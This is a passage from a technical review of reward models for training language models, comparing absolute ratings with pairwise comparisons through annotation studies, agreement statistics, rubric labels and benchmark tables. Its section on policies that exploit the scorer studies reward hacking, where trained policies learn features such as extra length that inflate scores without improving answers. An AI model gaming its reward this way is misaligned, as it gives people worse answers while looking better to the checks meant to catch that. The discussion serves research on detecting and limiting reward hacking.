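No one has yet trained a pointwise generative model and a pairwise judge on the same pairs, given both the same number of calls during policy training, and had people evaluate the resulting policies. That experiment would settle the choice between them.

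### Policies that exploit the scorer

Any of these rewards can fail if the policy finds answers that score well without being good. Best-of-N selection can reveal this problem before training, because a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include an answer the scorer overrates. Jiang and colleagues ran this test on 100 WildBench prompts, using a leading language model's scores as the measure of true quality. Answers chosen by Skywork and by Rubric-RM, an earlier rubric-based reward model, got worse once N exceeded 8. Those chosen by Rubric-ARROW stayed close in quality to the best available answers.

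Ordinary noise in the scores would not produce such a decline, because in the normal model above the gain grows with $m_N$ however weak the correlation. A decline means that the highest scores increasingly go to answers with some misleading feature. If 2% of answers have such a feature and the scorer always ranks them highest, a sample of 8 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 64 has a 73% chance.

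The result is encouraging for Rubric-ARROW, but the test used only 100 prompts. The model that measured quality also used a rubric, which could have favoured a rubric-based scorer, although Rubric-RM did not benefit from this. Selection also applies less optimisation pressure than policy training, because choosing the best of N can make an answer at most N times as likely, whereas policy training can make a rare answer common.

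Length offers some evidence from policy training itself. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version, which estimates the win rate with the effect of length removed. Jiang and colleagues report both figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO:

| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 36.2 | −2.7 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 50.5 | 45.6 | 4.9 |
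| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 53.2 | 42.7 | 10.5 |
| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | 51.4 | 44.9 | 6.5 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 50.9 | 49.3 | 1.6 |

The policy trained with RM-R1 has the highest raw win rate, but it loses 10.5 points when the rate is adjusted for length, so it seems to have learned that longer answers win. Rubric-ARROW's policy loses only 1.6 points, and the version with only a warm-up loses 6.5, so reinforcement learning on preferences apparently made the scorer harder to exploit through length. The table can't show whether the policies exploit other features, such as a confident tone.

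Rubric scores can also be exploited, because a weighted average lets a policy offset a failure on one criterion with easy gains on others. MatrixReward's distance formula is meant to make this harder, and Shen and colleagues found that replacing it with a weighted average of the same win rates lowered the benchmark average from 63.02 to 59.83. Adjusting the weights during training does not reliably solve the problem. AMRP, which shifts weight towards criteria on which the policy is falling short or has stopped improving, scored 52.21 in their test, below plain pointwise GRPO at 54.77.

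A scorer can also stop being useful because it no longer distinguishes between the policy's answers. *Think Before You Score* measures this while training an image-editing policy. Its 9B scorer first learned from annotated scores and then from about 4,000 pairs, with a reward based on the opposite-side mean. By step 300, the spread of its scores within a group had fallen by 14.9%, compared with 50.5% for EditScore, a 72B scorer. *Think Before You Score* interprets the smaller drop as a sign that its training signal lasts longer. But the policies trained with the two scorers reached 4.52 and 4.51 on one editing benchmark, so the smaller drop had not yet led to visibly better images.

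Most of the policy results come from runs too short to rule out later exploitation of the reward model. Jian and colleagues evaluated their instruction-following policies at step 128, and Song and colleagues trained for one pass through the data. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one with the best validation score, which is sound practice but doesn't show whether the policy got worse afterward. A developer planning a longer run would need to track the policy's quality with a judge not used in its training, and stop when the judge's assessments no longer improve even though the reward keeps rising.

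## Judging whether comparisons can replace absolute ratings

Developers train on comparisons because absolute ratings are supposedly more expensive and noisier. Jian and colleagues make both claims, and Song and colleagues make the one about cost, but neither team measured anything to support them. Other researchers have measured how quickly and reliably people give each kind of label, though mostly on tasks much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers.

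### Speed and accuracy in simple tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Each person received one of two versions at random. One asked for a number for every item, and the other asked which of two items had the higher number. To measure errors in both versions the same way, they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error.

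| Task | Error, comparing (%) | Error, rating (%) | Median time, comparing (s) | Median time, rating (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29 | 31 | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of search results | 22 | 27 | 105 | 185 |
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 | 98 | 181 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40 | 46 | 144 | 525 |
| People's ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 | 84 | 305 |
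| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 | 66 | 134 |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error for those two tasks is how often people disagreed with one another.

Comparing was faster and more accurate than rating in every task. This contradicts the natural argument that ratings must contain at least as much information as comparisons because anyone can sort them into an order. That argument assumes people compare two items by first rating each one, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't.

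The advantage was largest where a rating required a number that most people don't know, such as the distance between two cities. Rating an answer from 1 to 5 doesn't require such knowledge. The tagline and search result tasks are closer to judging a chatbot's answers, and their errors differ by only 2 and 5 points. Comparing still took 27% and 43% less time, but these times are for whole tasks, so they depend on how many judgments each version required.

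Comparisons probably save less time when answers are long, because annotators spend most of their time reading. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the conversation context averages 2,638 characters and each answer averages 1,695. Comparing two answers therefore means reading about 6,000 characters, which takes roughly four minutes. Rating both answers requires the same reading, and the annotator then chooses two numbers instead of one preference. An annotator who rates only one answer reads about 4,300 characters, so a single rating may well take less time than a single comparison.

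Explaining a label in writing can take more work than choosing it. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators write 50 to 250 words to justify each answer's helpfulness rating, but only 10 to 50 words to justify a comparison. Rating both answers in a pair therefore requires at least 100 words, while comparing them requires at least 10. A developer who dropped the explanations would remove most of the difference in work between rating and comparing.

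The same guidelines tell annotators to rate each answer on five scales before comparing the two. Song and colleagues trained IRPM on these comparisons without using the ratings, but the annotators had already done the work of rating. Rating the answers first may also have improved the comparisons.

### How much less noise a comparison needs

One comparison contains less information than two ratings, so it has to be less noisy to be worth as much. Suppose $n$ people judge the same two answers, and all errors follow a normal distribution. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the error in one rating, and $\sigma_c$ that of the error in the gap a person perceives when comparing. If the answers are close in quality, the estimates of the true gap $\Delta$ have variances of

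$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{ratings}}) = \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{comparisons}}) \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

Comparisons give the better estimate when their noise variance, $\sigma_c^2$, is below about 1.27 times that of ratings, $\sigma_r^2$. If people compared answers by silently rating each one, $\sigma_c^2$ would be $2\sigma_r^2$, and ratings would give the better estimate. For comparisons to be better, seeing the answers side by side must therefore reduce that variance by at least 36%. This calculation treats ratings as continuous, and rounding them to a five-point scale would favor comparisons.

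A comparison also tells us less about the size of the quality gap between two answers when one is obviously better. If the gap is two standard deviations of the comparison noise, 98% of people choose the better answer, and each choice gives about a fifth as much information about the gap as a choice between nearly equal answers.

Shah and colleagues prove that, as the number of judgments grows, the error falls at the same rate for both kinds of label. Which kind is better therefore depends on the noise and the range of qualities. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also gives a rule that does not depend on the number of items or judgments. However, the proven bounds are too loose to settle most practical cases. Shah and colleagues' bounds guarantee an advantage for comparisons only if $\sigma_c^2$ is less than one-eightieth of $\sigma_r^2$. Their practical advice is more useful.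 They suggest collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

### Whether annotators agree more when comparing

For chatbot answers, the available evidence on noise is mostly agreement between annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports this agreement for a dataset whose annotators rated each of two answers and then compared them. The measure is a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises larger disagreements more.

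| Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.489 |
| Three closest comparisons per pair, without pairs whose labels still differ widely | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average preference rounds to zero | 0.878 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 0.791 |

Annotator agreement is often quoted as 0.878 for comparisons and 0.791 for ratings, but most of the agreement on comparisons comes from filtering. Before filtering, annotators agreed only moderately. Keeping the three closest labels raises agreement almost by definition, though HelpSteer2 used a similar rule for its ratings. The last step removes pairs on which annotators could not agree which answer was better, and the ratings had no equivalent step. The agreement on comparisons before that step, 0.843, is therefore the fairer figure to set against 0.791.

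The remaining gap of 0.05 may partly reflect the scale. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if annotators' labels were unrelated, so for the same actual disagreement, it is higher when labels are more spread out. In HelpSteer3, the multilingual part has a lower kappa than the general part (0.857 versus 0.896), but its annotators disagreed slightly less. Multiplying $1-\kappa$ by twice the variance of the preferences gives a mean squared disagreement of roughly 0.83 for the multilingual part and 0.87 for the general part. HelpSteer2's comparison scale has no middle option, which also spreads the labels out.

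Comparisons and absolute ratings mostly agree. In HelpSteer2, annotators' preferences have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings, though this may be high because the same people gave both. Comparisons add the most information where ratings tie. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

### Training on both labels for the same answers

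Wang and colleagues used these labels for the most direct test so far. They trained scalar models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to predict the ratings, to fit the comparisons, or to do both in turn. The figures are RewardBench accuracy in per cent:

| Training labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five scales | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, order only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
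| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then order only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then strength as a weight | 93.7 |

In this experiment, comparisons matched ratings only when the annotators also stated how much better the chosen answer was and the loss used that information well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little, since 93.0 and 92.7 are almost equal, but this holds only when preference strength is used. A model trained on comparisons that record only which answer is better scored 1.5 points below one trained on ratings, and adding such comparisons to a model already trained on ratings lowered its accuracy slightly.

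The benchmark also tests only whether a model ranks two answers correctly, which is what models learn best from comparisons. The models differed more in the level of their scores. The ratings model generally stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best comparison-trained model, which started from the ratings model, scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.65. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the ratings model for filtering data by a fixed threshold and the comparison-trained one for RLHF.

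Later work fits this division. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an experiment in which adding quality levels to comparisons halved the calibration error and left the rankings almost unchanged. *Think Before You Score* trains its scorer on annotated scores and then on pairs, the same order that worked best on HelpSteer2.

The 2024 experiment used models that output only a number. The results might differ for a generative model, because it starts with some ability to rate answers and may need less help with the scale.

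### What the regression baseline in IRPM shows

Song and colleagues appear to answer this question for current models with a baseline called MSE-32B. MSE stands for mean squared error, the usual loss for training a model to predict a number. All four models in the table start from Qwen3-32B, and the last three were trained on the same 21,000 filtered pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
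|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B, writes an evaluation | 76.8 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| MSE-32B | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

The 8.2-point gap between MSE-32B and IRPM is weak evidence against absolute ratings, because MSE-32B probably learned to predict numbers derived from preferences, such as 1 for a chosen answer and 0 for a rejected one. The paper doesn't specify those numbers, but it describes the training pairs as having preference labels with strengths and mentions no human ratings of single answers.

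Targets of 0 and 1 would be a poor substitute for ratings, because an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one would get a 0, and a bad answer that beat a worse one would get a 1. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because it uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If Song and colleagues trained MSE-32B on such targets, its low score shows that 0 and 1 are bad ratings, but not how well human ratings would have worked.

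About half of the gap is also unrelated to the labels. The untrained model already beats MSE-32B by 4.0 points, presumably because it can reason in writing before it scores. IRPM keeps that ability, while a regression model normally outputs only a number. The scalar Bradley–Terry model is more comparable to MSE-32B and beats it by 2.7 points.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would train one generative scorer on human ratings and another on comparisons of the same answers, with equal annotation budgets. The reinforcement learning could stay almost the same. For ratings, the trainer could reward each judgment rollout by its closeness to the human score $h$:

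$$R(s) = -|s - h|$$

For comparisons, it would use the opposite-side mean as before. The test would need one group trained only on which response was preferred and another also trained on how strongly it was preferred, because the result on HelpSteer2 depended on preference strength. A further group could train on ratings converted to comparisons, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the reward.

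A first version of the test could use HelpSteer2 without new annotation, because 7,118 of its pairs have both ratings and a clear preference. But its annotators compared the answers after rating them, so rating may have improved the comparisons. A full test would assign rating and comparing to different people and record how long each task took. If comparing a pair took 27% less time than rating both answers, as with the taglines, the same budget would buy 36% more pairs.

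The results should also include how reliably each scorer discards answers below a threshold, since absolute ratings should help most with that task.

### Information beyond the order of two answers

The newer methods use order together with other information, and the next table lists that information. Some of it concerns the quality of a single answer, and the rest concerns the size of the difference between two answers.

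| Information | Method | Source | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of what each score means | PaTaRM, IRPM | Researchers | In the prompt |
| Scores in about 35,600 evaluations of single answers | PaTaRM | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | As text to imitate in the warm-up |
| Human helpfulness ratings | PaTaRM, in 3,051 of 20,853 pairs | HelpSteer2 annotators | To decide which answer is chosen |
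| Verdicts on single criteria | Rubric-ARROW | GPT-5-mini | As text to imitate in the warm-up |
| Preference strengths | IRPM | HelpSteer3 annotators | To select pairs and set the margin |
| Correct final results | J1, in 5,000 of 22,000 pairs | Mathematics problems | To decide which answer is rejected |

IRPM's prompt divides the scale into five bands and describes each one. An answer gets 6 to 8 if it is mostly helpful with minor problems, and 4 to 6 if the user would have to edit it heavily. Any answer with harmful content must score between 0 and 1, however good the rest of it is. A model could not learn that rule from a comparison between two harmful answers.

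These bands define what a 6 means, but the reward doesn't enforce them. PaTaRM's prompt also describes what its scores mean, and the scores still drifted during training. The bands therefore set a starting level that reinforcement learning can shift. Removing the bands, or attaching different numbers to the same descriptions, would show how much of the final level comes from the prompt.

PaTaRM's warm-up uses absolute ratings, since the model learns to imitate scores that a larger model gave to single answers. PaTaRM does avoid collecting new human ratings, and its claim to need no "explicit rating labels" makes sense if it refers to those.

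PaTaRM also uses human ratings indirectly, because roughly 15% of its reinforcement learning pairs come from HelpSteer2. Training uses only the order of these ratings, not their absolute values, but collecting them still cost money.

IRPM is the strongest case for training without ratings, because it has no warm-up and none of its training targets is a score for a single answer. However, it does depend on preference strength. Qwen3-8B's average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose from 67.6% before training to 74.0% after, and about half of that gain came only when Song and colleagues used preference strength to select pairs and set the margin.

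The starting model also contributes a great deal, since Qwen3-8B could already score answers fairly well before any reward training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved much more, which is better evidence that comparisons can teach scoring. But its starting average of 40.1% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it was probably failing to write usable scores for many answers. Some of its improvement may come from learning to follow the format.

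A capable language model can learn to rank answers better from comparisons, without new human ratings, if someone supplies a written scale and preferably the strength of each preference. Comparisons alone have not taught a model what each rating means, so the papers' headline claims are broader than the evidence supports.

### Labels for each criterion

Labeling whether each answer meets each criterion in a rubric provides more information than comparing two answers. Xie and colleagues point out that these labels also yield preferences, since adding up the weighted results for each answer shows which total is higher. The labels can't be recovered from a preference, because six criteria and two answers allow 4,096 patterns of verdicts, and a comparison reduces each pattern to one winner or a tie.

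The annotator makes twelve judgments instead of one, but this may take less than twelve times the work because they read the answers only once. The HelpSteer3 guidelines already include a similar task, with twelve checkboxes per answer for specific faults, such as incorrect information, missing information or an unwarranted refusal. These checkboxes are the same for every prompt, whereas someone has to write each prompt-specific rubric.

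Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, instead of people to supply the labels. Their PointRubric dataset covers general questions and has 25,008 labels for 4,168 answers, and their RaR-Science-Static dataset covers science questions with 6 to 11 criteria each. They then tested three ways of getting small models to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts: writing a verdict, using the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", and using a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the question, the answer and one criterion. The probe is trained on the labels while the language model stays unchanged.

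The table gives weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for the science questions. Macro-F1 averages performance on the criteria that answers meet and the criteria they fail. Both metrics run from 0 to 1.

| Judge | PointRubric | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, written verdict | 0.518 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, word probabilities | 0.766 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.875 | 0.835 |
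| Qwen3-8B, written verdict | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.914 | 0.864 |

The small model evidently contains information about whether an answer meets a criterion, but it can't reliably express that information in words. About 10,000 labels from PointRubric's training questions were enough to extract it.

The probe also worked as a reward. GRPO with the 1.7B probe raised a policy's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. Using written verdicts from an 8B judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. This is good evidence that criterion labels can produce a fast and useful scorer, though one that doesn't provide a written evaluation.

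This result is weaker evidence that criterion labels beat comparisons, because none of these judges learned from comparisons. The 8B judge was not trained on the labels, so the difference between 0.643 and 0.594 reflects both the value of detailed labels and the value of training on any labels. Xie and colleagues could have separated the two by converting their criterion labels into preferences and training a third scorer on those preferences.

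### Ratings from strong models

When a language model provides the labels, comparisons lose much of their cost advantage over ratings. Rating two answers takes two calls, and comparing them also takes two if the developer runs both orders to control for position bias. Comparisons may still be more accurate, since models usually rank a pair slightly better when they see both answers.

The quality of machine ratings varies with the task and the model. When a human checked 100 PointRubric answers, GPT-4o's verdicts had 90.9% weighted agreement with the human's, and its total scores gave the same preference as the human's in 96.0% of 50 pairs. Disagreements clustered in softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. The preference figure is probably inflated, because Xie and colleagues generated some answers to score full marks and others to score very low, which makes many pairs easy to judge.

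Ordinary preference data give a less favourable result. In Liu and Wang's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores contradicted the preference label in about 20% of pairs. A developer who replaced the labels with machine ratings would therefore change about a fifth of them, though some of those were surely wrong.

Training on machine ratings has also had mixed effects. Imitating GPT-5-mini's verdicts produced most of Rubric-ARROW's improvement, while imitating the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct temporarily lowered PaTaRM's accuracy on RM-Bench. The two experiments differ in several ways, but training a model on ratings from a weaker one is an obvious risk.

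Reward models can also learn the preferences of whoever rated their training data. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with a Skywork model whose training data included judgments by GPT-4. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the tricky-chat tests labelled by people, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the tests labelled by GPT-4. A reward model trained on one model's ratings can thus look excellent on a benchmark labelled by the same model.

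A developer can use a small set of human ratings to check whether the scorer rates too high or too low on average, without replacing the rest of the data. If the differences between the scorer's ratings and the human ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 400 rated answers are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.1 points. The developer can subtract that average from the scorer's ratings and repeat the check after each retraining. This corrects only the average, so the sample should include every kind of prompt on which the developer plans to use a threshold.
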